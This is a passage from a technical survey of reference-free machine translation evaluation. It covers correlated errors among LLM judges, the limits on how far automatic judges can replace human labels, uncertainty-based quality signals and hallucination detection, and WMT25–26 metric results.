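P(i answers a and j answers b | Y) = P(i answers a | Y) × P(j answers b | Y)

The paper suggests that this may nearly hold for advisers who haven't talked to each other, or for programs built on different principles or independent information. It is unlikely to hold for language models trained on much of the same text.

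If the judges' errors are not independent, the estimates of their accuracy are usually too high. Take three judges who are each 80% accurate but whose errors have a correlation of 0.6. Each pair will agree on about 87% of cases, and the equations will give each judge an estimated accuracy of 93%. If their errors are identical, the estimate is 100%.

Later methods mostly changed the mathematics and kept some form of the independence assumption. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) uses the covariances between the judges' answers and again assumes independence. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) shows that a fourth judge can sometimes reveal that the assumption is violated, because different groups of three then give inconsistent results. But if all four judges share errors to the same degree,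 the equations above would give the same wrong estimate for every group of three.

Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, add logical constraints. If a thing can't belong to two categories at once and the judges' answers put it in both, at least one answer must be wrong. Their estimates came within a few percentage points of the true accuracy on four datasets. For translation, a similar constraint would be that a judge can't prefer translation A to B, B to C and C to A. Constraints like this catch inconsistent mistakes, but they miss a mistake the judge makes every time, such as taking the German word "Kater" to mean a cat even where it means a hangover.

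*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) also applies the Dawid–Skene method to a panel of language models acting as judges, to measure how uncertain the panel's verdict on each item is. The majority vote decides which of the two inferred labels is which, but swapping them would not change the measured uncertainty. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compares a panel of nine models with what nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have achieved. The Dawid–Skene method and weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap, even with access to the correct answers.

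### Why adding judges stops helping

Averaging the scores of several judges cancels out some of their errors, but only the part they don't share. Suppose that k judges have errors with the same variance σ², and that the correlation between any two judges' errors is r. The average has k variance terms and k(k − 1) covariance terms, all divided by k²:

error variance of the average = [kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ²] / k² = σ² × (r + (1 − r)/k)

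As k grows, (1 − r)/k shrinks towards zero but r does not change. With r = 0.6, ten judges still leave 64% of a single judge's error variance, and a million would leave 60%. Asking the same model for a score many times has the same limit, because repetition averages out the random variation between its answers but not the errors it has learned.

This limits how much a panel can improve selection. In the earlier example, one judge with an error of 4 points raised quality by 4.5 points when picking the best of 100 candidates. The average of ten such judges would raise it by 6.9 points if their errors were independent, but by only 5.1 if the correlation r between their errors were 0.6.

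We can also express the limit as the number of independent judges that would leave the same error variance:

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If the errors of n judges have an average pairwise correlation of r, the judges provide as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. For ten judges with r = 0.6, that number is 1.6, and adding judges can't raise it above 1/r, or 1.7. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, use this formula for panels of language models, whose errors they found to be substantially correlated. They caution that it measures lost information and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

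Ignoring the correlation can also make a chance difference between two systems look real. In one example, ten judges each compared 100 pairs of answers, which gave 1,000 votes. A test that treated every vote as independent found a statistically significant difference, but a test that counted each pair once did not. The two tests conflicted in this way in up to 28% of the comparisons between systems.

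### How many human labels a judge can replace

If scores and agreement can't establish accuracy, we need some human labels, but a cheap judge might reduce how many. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculated the largest possible reduction. They assume that each of a model's outputs is either right or wrong, and that the aim is to estimate the share that are right. People label a random sample, while the judge labels as many outputs as we like. A debiasing method then uses the human labels to estimate how far the judge's verdicts are off on average, and corrects for it.

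The best possible saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the truth. No unbiased method can stretch the human labels by more than this factor:

1 / (1 − ρ²)

Dorner and colleagues then prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the model's outputs are. This limits the factor to at most 2, so a job that needs 1,000 human labels without a judge still needs at least 500 with one, however many verdicts the judge supplies.

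High agreement with the truth doesn't get round this. Suppose that 900 of a model's 1,000 translations are right, and that three judges each give 900 correct verdicts:

| Bad translations missed | Good translations rejected | ρ² | Labels needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.44 | 556 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.20 | 802 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

The judge in the last row approves everything. It is right 90% of the time because the model is, and its verdicts carry no information. Agreement is also weak evidence of which of two models is better. A judge that agrees with the truth 90% of the time can overrate one model by 10 points and underrate another by 10, so its raw verdicts guarantee the right order only if the models are more than 20 points apart.

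Shared errors greatly reduce the number of labels a judge can save. Dorner and colleagues consider yes-or-no questions on which the evaluated model is right whenever the judge is right, and also on some questions that the judge gets wrong. The judge marks answers by comparing them with its own, so it approves every mistake the model makes and rejects every correct answer the model gives where the judge is wrong. The factor is then at most 1.125, which saves only 11% of the labels. If the judge grades several such models without debiasing, it ranks them in exactly the reverse order.

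In experiments, the savings were often below the theoretical limit. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the factor exceeded 2 only when leading models judged a much weaker model, Llama 2 7B. When GPT-4 judged chatbot answers, the factor came close to 2 in some cases.

The limit of 2 does not apply if judging is easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model raises the limit to 4. A model that judges its own translations gains from this only if its verdicts are more reliable than the translations. Choosing which outputs people label, instead of sampling uniformly, can also help. But when GPT-4 judged stronger models on MMLU, Dorner and colleagues found that the factor stayed below 2 in each of the 57 subjects.

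Human ratings of translations are usually given on a scale rather than as right or wrong, so the limit of 2 doesn't directly apply. The formula still holds for the standard debiasing method when it has unlimited scores from the judge. A correlation of 0.6 would then reduce the number of human ratings needed by 36%. Recognising hard sentences does help here, because the aim is to estimate average quality over many sentences.

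People who only want to rank models may not need an accurate judge, provided that its errors don't depend on which model it is judging. Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge on MMLU that gave the right answer 60% of the time and a random wrong answer otherwise. It ranked the models almost perfectly. Llama 3 70B was right 79% of the time but made systematic errors, and as a judge it got the order of the top ten models badly wrong.

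## What a model's own probabilities say about its translations

At every step, a translation model calculates a probability for each token it could write next, so developers can use these probabilities to score its translations without training a separate judge or paying raters. Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, tested how closely such scores follow human ratings. The translation systems they used are old, but researchers still use the same kinds of scores.

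### Signals from one translation and from many

The simplest signal is the average log-probability of the output's tokens. Prism-src uses the same average, but here the model scores its own translation. This average ignores the tokens that the model considered and did not choose. Entropy takes them into account. If the possible next tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy of that step is:

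H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Entropy is 0 if one token has all the probability and highest if every token is equally likely. The average entropy over all steps gives a score for the sentence.

Other signals come from running the model several times on the same sentence. Developers can sample several translations or use dropout, which switches off a random part of the network on each pass. Fomicheva and colleagues ran 30 passes with dropout. In one version, they averaged the original translation's log-probability over the passes. In another, they generated new translations with the altered networks and measured how similar these were to each other.

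One Estonian sentence in the study is about fishing for Nile perch and kapenta in Lake Tanganyika. The model translated it as "There is a silver thread and candle from Tanzeri." When the model translated it again with dropout, one result was "The puzzle is being caught in the chicken's gavel and the coffin." For a sentence that the model translated well, the versions produced with dropout differed only in details, such as "split" or "gap".

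Professional translators rated 1,000 test translations in each of six language pairs from 0 to 100. The table shows Pearson correlations with their ratings, with the sign reversed for entropy:

| Signal | Sinhala–English | Nepali–English | Estonian–English | Romanian–English | English–German | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
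| Average entropy | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Log-probability with dropout | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Similarity of dropout translations | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Best judge trained on human ratings | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The dropout signals did about as well as the trained judge in four of the six language pairs, although they used no human ratings. Some of their agreement with human ratings may come from detecting which sentences are hard to translate, since each correlation compares translations of different source sentences.

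The correlations were lowest for German, where nearly all the translations were good. Half of the German ratings lay between 81 and 93, compared with 50 and 92 for Romanian. Current models translate many languages well, so the German figures are probably the better guide to how well these signals would work today.

An average log-probability can also hide a very poor translation. Translations of two Estonian sentences had averages of −0.50 and −0.48, but raters gave the first 62 points and the second 1. In the second, very high probabilities for common function words offset low probabilities for the words that carried the meaning.

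The plain average also changed little on unfamiliar text. It was −0.440 for Estonian sentences like those in the training data and −0.445 for sentences unlike them. With dropout, the averages were −0.592 and −0.685, a wider gap.

### Why a good translation can have a low probability

Suppose a sentence has one good translation, and the model gives it a probability of 0.8, which is a log-probability of −0.22. If another sentence has five equally good translations that split that 0.8 evenly, each has a probability of 0.16 and a log-probability of −1.83. The model is equally likely to translate either sentence well, but each good translation of the second gets a much worse score.

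Entropy has the same problem. If the remaining 0.2 of the probability goes to a single wrong translation in each case, the entropy is 0.50 for the first sentence and 1.79 for the second.

*Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity* (Dinh and Niehues, 2026) traces this to how models learn. If the training data translates "Ich werde anfangen" once as "I will begin" and once as "I will start", each example teaches the model that the other's last word is wrong. The model does best by dividing the probability between "begin" and "start". It would have to divide it anyway, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one.

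Length causes a different distortion. The probability of a whole translation is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a translation of 20 tokens at 70% each has a probability of only 0.08%. An empty translation has a single token, the marker that ends the text. If the model gives that marker a 0.1% chance at the start, the empty translation is more probable than the 20-token one.

In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) searched exhaustively for the most probable output of an English–German model and found that it was empty for more than half of the sentences. Ordinary decoding seldom produced these empty outputs only because it doesn't search widely enough to find them. Averaging log-probabilities over tokens removes the advantage of short outputs, but it also makes a single bad word count for less. A 20-token translation with one token at 5% and 19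 at 90% gets about the same average as one with all 20 tokens at 78%.

### Pooling equally good wordings

In *Are Generative Models Underconfident?* (2025), Dinh and Niehues address divided probability by adding it back together. They sort the possible next tokens by probability, find the last sharp drop, and treat the tokens above it as likely alternatives. If the model chose one of these tokens, its score is the total probability of the group. For example, if "begin" and "start" each had a probability of 45%, either word would score 90%.

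Across 14 combinations of model and task, the boosted score had an average correlation of 0.29 with automatic quality scores, compared with 0.22 for entropy and 0.09 for plain probability. The comparison with plain probability is not quite fair, because the plain score multiplied the tokens' probabilities, which penalised long outputs, while the boosted score averaged them.

In their 2026 paper, Dinh and Niehues add a second output layer that scores each token separately, so that several can score close to 1. They train it without human ratings. For English–German translations by Tower, a translation model with seven billion parameters, the correlation with a reference-based judge was 0.15 for plain probability, 0.41 for boosted probability and 0.47 for the new layer. CometKiwi reached 0.56, but it belongs to the same model family as that judge.

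Human ratings were available for other systems' translations, which Tower scored as if it had written them. CometKiwi's scores correlated better with these ratings on WMT24 texts, averaging 0.38 against 0.22 for the new layer, but the new layer did better on biomedical texts, with 0.33 against 0.20. Much of CometKiwi's advantage on WMT24 evidently comes from training on similar texts.

Semantic entropy applies the same idea to whole answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled several answers to a question, grouped those that meant the same and calculated the entropy over the groups. In the example with five good translations, grouping them would lower the entropy from 1.79 back to 0.50. The method detects answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next, but not a false answer that the model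 gives every time.

Pooling can also make a bad translation look better. The speech model Whisper Tiny translated a Chinese sentence about trains, cars and other transport as "There we have it." After "There we", the most probable next words were "are", "have" and "go", which are natural English but unrelated to the source. Dinh and Niehues found that their boosted score worked better for larger Whisper models, which translate better and are less likely to concentrate probability on irrelevant words.

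### Translations that have lost touch with the source

In machine translation, a hallucination is output largely or wholly unrelated to the source. For example, one German–English model produced "The staff were very friendly and helpful" from a sentence about moving into the rooms, opening the windows and enjoying the view.

That example comes from *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022). The model translated about 1.3 million sentences, and professional translators labelled 3,415 outputs that various detectors had flagged. Of these labelled outputs, about 60% were correct and 9% were hallucinations. Average log-probability was the best detector that needed no reference, and it did about as well as COMET, a trained metric that uses one. COMET-QE, a version that uses no reference, missed almost all the outputs with no connection to the source, perhaps because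 its training data contained few such failures. For ordinary translation errors, however, it did about as well as COMET.

*Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022) compared more detectors on the same data. It reports how often a detector scores a randomly chosen hallucination worse than a randomly chosen output that isn't one, where guessing would achieve 50%.

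| Detector | Output with no connection to the source | All hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 93.5% | 83.0% |
| COMET-QE | 66.1% | 70.2% |
| ALTI, the source's estimated contribution to the output | 98.7% | 84.9% |
| LaBSE, an outside model that compares meanings | 98.5% | 91.7% |

ALTI uses the translation model's internals to estimate how much each new word depends on the source and how much on the words the model has already written. It detected output completely unrelated to the source almost perfectly. Ordinary errors were harder to detect because their log-probabilities and ALTI scores were distributed much like those of correct translations.

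These results may overstate how well the detectors work, since translators labelled only outputs that at least one detector had flagged. The detectors could all have missed a fluent hallucination to which the model assigned a high probability.

The model could usually translate the sentences on which it hallucinated, which explains why its repeated attempts disagreed with the hallucinations. Guerreiro and colleagues took 200 outputs with low log-probability, generated ten alternatives for each using dropout, and used COMET-QE to choose one. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%.

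Xu, Agrawal and colleagues also found that signals from inside the model detected hallucinations better than strong quality estimation classifiers in English–Chinese and German–English tests (*Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, 2023). But the ranking of detectors may not carry over to other languages. Dale, Voita and colleagues tested 18 translation directions in *HalOmi* (2023) and found that conclusions from a single language pair largely did not hold for others. Detectors are most needed for languages with little training data. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) reports hallucination rates well above 10% in some directions.

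### Asking the model how sure it is

We can also ask a language model how confident it is instead of reading its probabilities. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models answer questions and then estimate the probability that their answers were true. Large models were often well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers they rated 80% likely were true. Most of those questions had one correct answer, though, whereas a sentence can have many correct translations.

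In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026) asked Aya23 and Llama3-70B to assess their own translations from English into five languages, without telling either model that it had written them. The models either listed doubtful passages or rated each word or token with a number or a phrase such as "fairly certain". The researchers compared these answers with errors that human annotators had marked.

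Every method was weak at finding errors. The main measure, F1, is high only if a method finds most of the errors and raises few false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. Random guessing scored 0.04 for Aya23 and 0.06 for Llama3-70B. Probability and entropy scored 0.12 or 0.13. The best form of stated confidence scored 0.13 for Aya23 and 0.17 for Llama3-70B, but the form that worked best for Llama3-70B was the worst for Aya23.

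The models' stated confidence had almost no relation to their probabilities. Numerical ratings of words came closest, with an average rank correlation with probability of 0.13 for Aya23 and 0.16 for Llama3-70B. The two kinds of signal might therefore work better together than either does alone. The numerical ratings were also coarse, since both models gave only multiples of 0.1, and Aya23's word ratings were nearly all multiples of 0.2.

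Entropy had the lowest calibration error, at 0.05 to 0.06, compared with about 0.25 for numerical ratings of words. But good calibration is easy to achieve when mistakes are rare. If 95% of tokens are correct, a method that gives every token a confidence of 95% is perfectly calibrated, even though it can't identify any errors.

Asking a model to grade its whole translation also gave mixed results. Dinh and Niehues had models grade their own WMT24 translations. Grades from Tower, whose training had included translation evaluation, had a correlation of 0.29 with the reference-based judge's scores. For OLMo, a general model with one billion parameters, the correlation was only 0.09. Entropy over ten sampled translations reached a correlation of no more than about 0.1 for either model.

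Post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, can make probabilities less reliable. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), calibration error on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.007 before this stage to 0.074 after it. A raw model learns to match how often each continuation occurs in text. Post-training rewards the answers that people prefer, which can raise their probabilities whether or not they are more likely to be right. Aya23 and Llama3-70B had both been through post-training, so the results of Marashian and colleagues don't show how much of the weakness post-training caused.

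### Mistakes with high probability

Uncertainty signals are best at detecting errors that the model could easily have avoided. When the model rarely saw a word in training, or writes a sentence that has little to do with the source, it usually gives substantial probability to other outputs too. This lowers the probability of the output it chose and makes repeated translations differ.

An error the model has learned firmly won't show up this way. If it always takes "Kater" to mean a cat, "cat" will have a probability close to 1, the entropy will be near zero and every sample will agree. It probably won't help to ask the model how sure it is, either.

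Tests on single words show that many errors have little effect on probability. In *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) used different signals to rank the tokens in Aya23's WMT24 translations by how likely they were to be errors. Average precision, roughly the share of real errors among the tokens ranked most suspicious, was 5% for random ranking, 8% for log-probability and 10% for entropy. The best of the trained judges reached only 16%.

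These figures are low partly because human editors disagree about what to change. Sarti and colleagues also had six professional editors correct the same set of translations from another model. On average, one editor's changes predicted another's with an average precision of 28%. Variation in log-probability under dropout reached 26%, compared with 17% for random ranking.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025) uses sentences whose context makes the correct gender clear, such as whether a doctor is a man or a woman. The gap in log-probability between correct and incorrect translations had a rank correlation of only 0.11 with how accurately the models translated gender, which could easily be due to chance. A related gap based on S3E, a form of entropy that accounts for similarity between outputs, had a correlation of −0.78. So a better uncertainty measure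 can sometimes provide information that plain probability doesn't.

Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026), in *Fact over Fiction*, suggest that confident errors make up a larger share of all errors as systems improve. They had eight systems translate 1,485 Sinhala sentences into English and used a trained detector to flag likely hallucinations. Low log-probability was most weakly correlated with the detector's flags for the strongest systems, with a rank correlation of −0.10 for one of them and −0.44 for a weak one.

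However, strong systems had far fewer flagged outputs, which alone can weaken a correlation. The counts are more consistent across systems. For each one, between 33% and 45% of the flagged translations were outside the 30% to which the system gave its lowest log-probabilities. People did not check these flags, and the detector sometimes flags harmless synonyms such as "said" for "stated", so some of the apparent confident errors are probably correct translations.

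## How well reference-free scores match human ratings

WMT's yearly contests compare scores based on a model's own probabilities, which need no reference, with scores from prompted judges, trained judges and judges that receive a reference. They check all the scores against human ratings of the same translations. In 2025, judges with references agreed best with people about single passages, but in 2026 the best judges without references were clearly ahead. The contest also changed between the two years, so better judges are only one possible explanation.

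### Results up to 2025

From 2021 to 2023, WMT's main system-level test was plain pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that a metric ranks in the same order as human raters. Before 2025, trained metrics usually matched human ratings better than metrics that count shared words, and GPT-4 ranked the 2022 systems more accurately than either.

Human references lost their lead over machine translation systems between 2022 and 2024. WMT has people rate the references along with the systems' translations, and *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) compared the results from those years. The reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024, when it came eighth out of 15 for English to Spanish. Annotators found at least one error in 19% to 87% of the reference segments, depending on the language pair.

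### References still helped in 2025

For WMT25, Lavie and colleagues tested 48 judges on 16 language pairs, with around 20 translation systems for each. They used long passages that an automatic estimator had rated as hard to translate. People rated only the half of these passages on which the systems' translations differed most.

The table shows average results for the 14 language pairs that had references. The system figures are soft pairwise accuracies, where guessing would give about 0.5. The segment figures are roughly how often the judge and people agreed on which of two translations of the same source was better, or that the two were equal.

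| Judge | Reference? | Systems | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | No | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref, a prompted reasoning model | Yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4, prompted | No | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1, compares numerical representations of words | Yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF, counts shared character sequences | Yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| COMET22, trained on human ratings | Yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
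| A trained judge that sees only the translation | No | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| CometKiwi22, trained on human ratings | No | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| UvA-MT, a model's own probabilities | No | 0.466 | 0.464 |

GPT-4.1, working without a reference, was best at ranking translation systems, but simple comparisons with a reference did better at scoring individual segments. Lavie and colleagues call the strength of these old methods surprising and couldn't fully explain it.

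Model probabilities matched human ratings poorly. UvA-MT trained its model, without any human ratings, to give better translations higher probabilities, but those probabilities still ranked the wrong system first slightly more often than the right one.

The judge that was given only the translation could not check its accuracy against the source or a reference, yet it beat CometKiwi22 at both levels and GPT-4.1 on segments. A judge can therefore get a fair segment score from the wording of the output alone, which is a reason for caution about the whole test.

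### Reference-free judges led in 2026

Tencent's report on *Hy-MT3* reproduces WMT26 results for eight priority language pairs, including Czech–German, English–Icelandic and English–Northern Sámi. The last column of the table is the average of the other two.

| Judge | Reference? | Systems | Segments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | 0.924 | 0.736 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 0.920 | 0.735 | 0.828 |
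| chrF | Yes | 0.890 | 0.601 | 0.746 |
| COMET22 | Yes | 0.862 | 0.610 | 0.736 |
| GEMBA-poly, using Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.884 | 0.510 | 0.697 |
| xCOMET-XXL | Yes | 0.822 | 0.540 | 0.681 |
| CometKiwi22 | No | 0.724 | 0.426 | 0.575 |

Reference-free judges took both the top and the bottom places, so the lack of a reference doesn't determine how good a judge is. Tencent's judge, TransRubric, also used Gemini 3.6 Flash without references but had it check translations against a detailed rubric. It averaged 0.832, so the rubric barely improved the model's performance.

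The official findings paper is subtitled "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", according to the conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26*. So good reference-free judging may not require a large commercial model, although the Llama entry in the table was well behind the leaders.

Several things changed between the two contests:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted judges | GPT-4.1, Claude 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash |
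| References | Written from scratch by translators | Corrected machine output, or machine translations chosen automatically |
| Human ratings | ESA or MQM | cESA, with several translations side by side |
| Segment statistic | Accuracy, with credit for ties | Correlation between score differences |

The reference-based baselines hardly changed. COMET22 dates from 2022 and chrF from 2015, so the 2026 table compares new language models with old reference-based methods.

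At the system level, prompted language models without references led in both years, and CometKiwi22 was far behind. Only the segment-level result changed, and WMT also changed the statistic it used at that level.

### How the statistic reorders judges

The 2025 segment statistic penalises judges that give many translations the same score. Suppose people score three translations of a sentence 90, 85 and 40, and two judges score them as follows:

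| Translation | People | Coarse judge | Fine judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 95 | 71 |
| B | 85 | 95 | 70 |
| C | 40 | 50 | 69 |

The fine judge orders all three pairs correctly. The coarse judge orders only two correctly because it gives A and B the same score. But the coarse judge correctly scores C much lower than the others, while the fine judge scores it nearly as high.

*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) introduced Pairwise Difference Pearson, which WMT used for 2026. This statistic correlates the differences between the judge's scores for translations of the same source with the differences between the human scores. If we count each pair in both directions, the correlation in this example is above 0.99 for the coarse judge and 0.91 for the fine one, so the two statistics rank the judges in opposite orders.

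Ties probably explain part of the language models' poor segment results in 2025. Prompted models tend to repeat a few round scores, as GPT-4 did with 95. Probabilities almost never tie, and UvA-MT, which uses them, beat Claude 4 on segments by 0.464 to 0.352, even though it was useless for ranking systems. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.730 on systems but only 0.176 on segments, below the 0.193 of a judge that saw only the source and so gave every translation of a passage the same score.

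Better models may explain the rest, but we would need to score the 2025 judges with the 2026 statistic to separate the two effects. The more useful statistic depends on the purpose. A developer choosing between similar candidates needs a judge that breaks ties correctly, while one looking for bad translations needs a judge that detects large differences.

The choice of statistic mattered much less for ranking translation systems. When Lavie and colleagues replaced soft pairwise accuracy with plain pairwise accuracy, no judge's result changed by more than 0.033. However, the soft version separated the judges into 20 statistically distinct ranks, compared with 10 for the plain version.

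The results of error-detection tests also depend on how researchers average them. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) warns that giving every segment equal weight can make judges that miss many errors look better than they are. If nine segments have one error each and a tenth has eleven, a judge that finds only the nine single errors has an average detection rate of 90% per segment, even though it has found 9 of the 20 errors.

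Developers can also avoid absolute scores. In *PEAR*, Proietti, Grundkiewicz and Post trained a reference-free judge to predict which of two translations is better and by how much. On WMT24 data, it did better than closely matched judges that scored one translation at a time.

### Does a reference help the same judge?

A fair test of references compares one judge with and without them. WMT25 included three close approximations:

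| Judge | Systems, with | Systems, without | Segments, with | Segments, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET22 and CometKiwi22 | 0.709 | 0.526 | 0.539 | 0.484 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.727 | 0.681 | 0.539 | 0.524 |
| TASER | 0.846 | 0.833 | 0.549 | 0.499 |

The reference-based version matched human ratings better than the reference-free version in every case. For ratings of whole systems, the gap was largest between COMET22 and CometKiwi22, which were trained on the same human ratings, and smallest for TASER, which uses OpenAI's o3 model. This fits the idea that a reference mainly supplies knowledge that a weak judge lacks.

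Even the small advantage of TASER's reference-based version may not come from the references. That version also scored two language pairs without references, English–Italian and English–Maasai, where it averaged 0.633 over the two levels, compared with 0.601 for the reference-free version. The gap of 0.032 is the same as on the 14 pairs with references. Some other difference between the versions may therefore have caused the whole gap, though two language pairs are too few to be sure.

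*Beyond "To whom it may concern"* provides a cleaner comparison. In five languages, giving Gemini 3 Flash a reference changed its correlation with human scores by less than 0.07. That change is small compared with the gap between COMET22 and CometKiwi22, but it isn't negligible, since Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol were only 0.002 apart on average at WMT26.

A poor reference can also make reference-based scores less accurate. Lavie and colleagues compared language pairs in which people clearly ranked the reference first with pairs in which they ranked it low. YiSi-1, chrF and similar methods were 0.14 to 0.16 less accurate at ranking systems on the pairs with poor references, while several reference-free language models were 0.14 to 0.20 more accurate.

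The models had no access to the references, so the references can't explain those improvements. The pairs with good references included Estonian and Icelandic, while those with poor ones were English–Russian, English–Chinese and Czech–German. The language models probably did better on the second group because they are generally better at those languages.

Kim and colleagues isolated the effect of bad references by deliberately damaging good ones. In one test, they replaced names, so that a reference about a painting by Vicente Siso mentioned Pablo Picasso instead. Such changes reversed the order of up to 8 of 36 pairs of systems. The segment-level results of this test need confirmation, though, because chrF scores rose by 43 points on average when the names were wrong, which seems far too much for changed names alone.

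Poor references are unlikely to explain the whole 2026 result. chrF depends entirely on the reference, and it could not have ranked systems with an accuracy of 0.890 if the references were poor enough to mislead judges badly. The evidence fits a simpler explanation, that the best language models have now learned enough about many languages to judge translations without a reference, while CometKiwi22 has not.

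### What averages over languages hide

An average over language pairs can hide complete failures in some of them. At WMT25, some systems answered in standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, wrote Serbian in the wrong script or mixed other languages into Bhojpuri. The automatic filter that selected systems for human rating had not flagged any major problem with these systems.

Lavie and colleagues tested how well judges could find catastrophic translations, meaning those to which an annotator gave fewer than 10 points out of 100. They chose the best possible cut-off for each judge and also tested a second human annotator. The table gives F1 scores as percentages:

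| Language | Second annotator | Claude 4 | GPT-4.1 | CometKiwi22 | Judge that sees only the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 98 | 77 | 84 | 84 | 76 |
| Bhojpuri | 78 | 61 | 39 | 58 | 18 |
| Serbian | 86 | 73 | 74 | 55 | 8 |
| Estonian | 24 | 19 | 23 | 14 | 14 |
| Icelandic | 46 | 49 | 54 | 41 | 26 |
| Russian | 13 | 16 | 15 | 13 | 13 |

If 61% of translations are catastrophic, a judge can get an F1 of 76% by flagging every translation without reading any. Claude 4's 77% for Arabic is only one point higher. The second annotator's 98% shows that people could easily tell which translations were in the wrong dialect.

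For Russian, even the second annotator reached only 13%. When very bad translations are rare, two people may not agree on which ones they are, so we can't infer much about the judge from a low score.

Scores can also mean different things in different languages. *XQ-MEval* (2026) finds that automatic judges score equally good translations differently across languages. Suppose a judge gives 90 points to good Italian translations and 75 to equally good Estonian ones. This bias doesn't distort comparisons between systems that translate the same texts into the same languages, because it affects them all equally. But if a company publishes every translation that scores above 80 without review, its editors will have to review all the good Estonian translations and none of the good Italian ones.

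For the smallest languages, developers may be unable to test their judge. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) describes a judge entered in WMT26 for 21 language pairs, including English–Northern Sámi, though neither Garland nor Berger speaks Northern Sámi. They made a practice set from 2,000 passages, treating half as correct and damaging the other half with omissions, random extra words and similar faults. They acknowledge that this is far from a real test set. A judge that detects random words may still miss a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning.

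### Finding translations without errors

Many users want to know which translations they can publish without anyone reading them, and don't need a precise score. WMT (2026) added a task for this, in which judges label each passage as error-free or not. A passage counts as error-free if its annotator gave it at least 85 points and marked no errors. Judges may not use references, since nobody would have one in practice.

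WMT scores the labels with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the Pearson correlation between two sets of yes-or-no labels. Write TP for error-free passages that the judge approves, TN for faulty ones that it rejects, FP for faulty ones that it approves and FN for error-free ones that it rejects:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 passages are error-free. A judge approves 200 passages, of which 120 are error-free and 80 contain errors. It labels 84% of the 1,000 passages correctly, but its MCC is only 0.5, and 40% of the passages it approves contain errors. A judge that rejects every passage is right 80% of the time, but its MCC is 0 by convention.

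The squared MCC is also the ρ² in Dorner and colleagues' formula for how many human labels a judge can save. With an MCC of 0.5, the judge would save at most 25% of the labels needed to estimate what share of passages are error-free.

The cut-off at 85 makes the human labels unreliable for passages that score near it. Even under cESA, two annotators typically differ by more than 13 points, so another annotator would label many of these passages differently. WMT warns that the cut-off may not suit other rating schemes.

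Garland and Berger designed their judge around this problem. It asks GPT-5.4 for a quality score but no list of errors, then converts the score to a yes or no. They found that two judges could separate good translations from bad ones about equally well, yet differ greatly in how much their MCC dropped when the cut-off moved. They preferred a judge with a slightly lower peak MCC and a wide range of acceptable cut-offs, because they couldn't know how the new human ratings would differ from the old ones.

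*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a different approach, in which a language model looks for accuracy, fluency and consistency errors separately. FACET then merges the results and approves a passage only if no errors remain. This avoids choosing a cut-off for an overall score, but a single false alarm will reject a perfect passage. False alarms are more likely in longer passages, and WMT's segments now contain several sentences.

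### How closely can a judge agree with people?

Because human ratings are noisy, even a perfect judge would not match them exactly. Suppose that each rater's score is the true quality plus an independent error, with variances σ_Q² and σ_E². The correlation between two raters is then:

r = σ_Q² / (σ_Q² + σ_E²)

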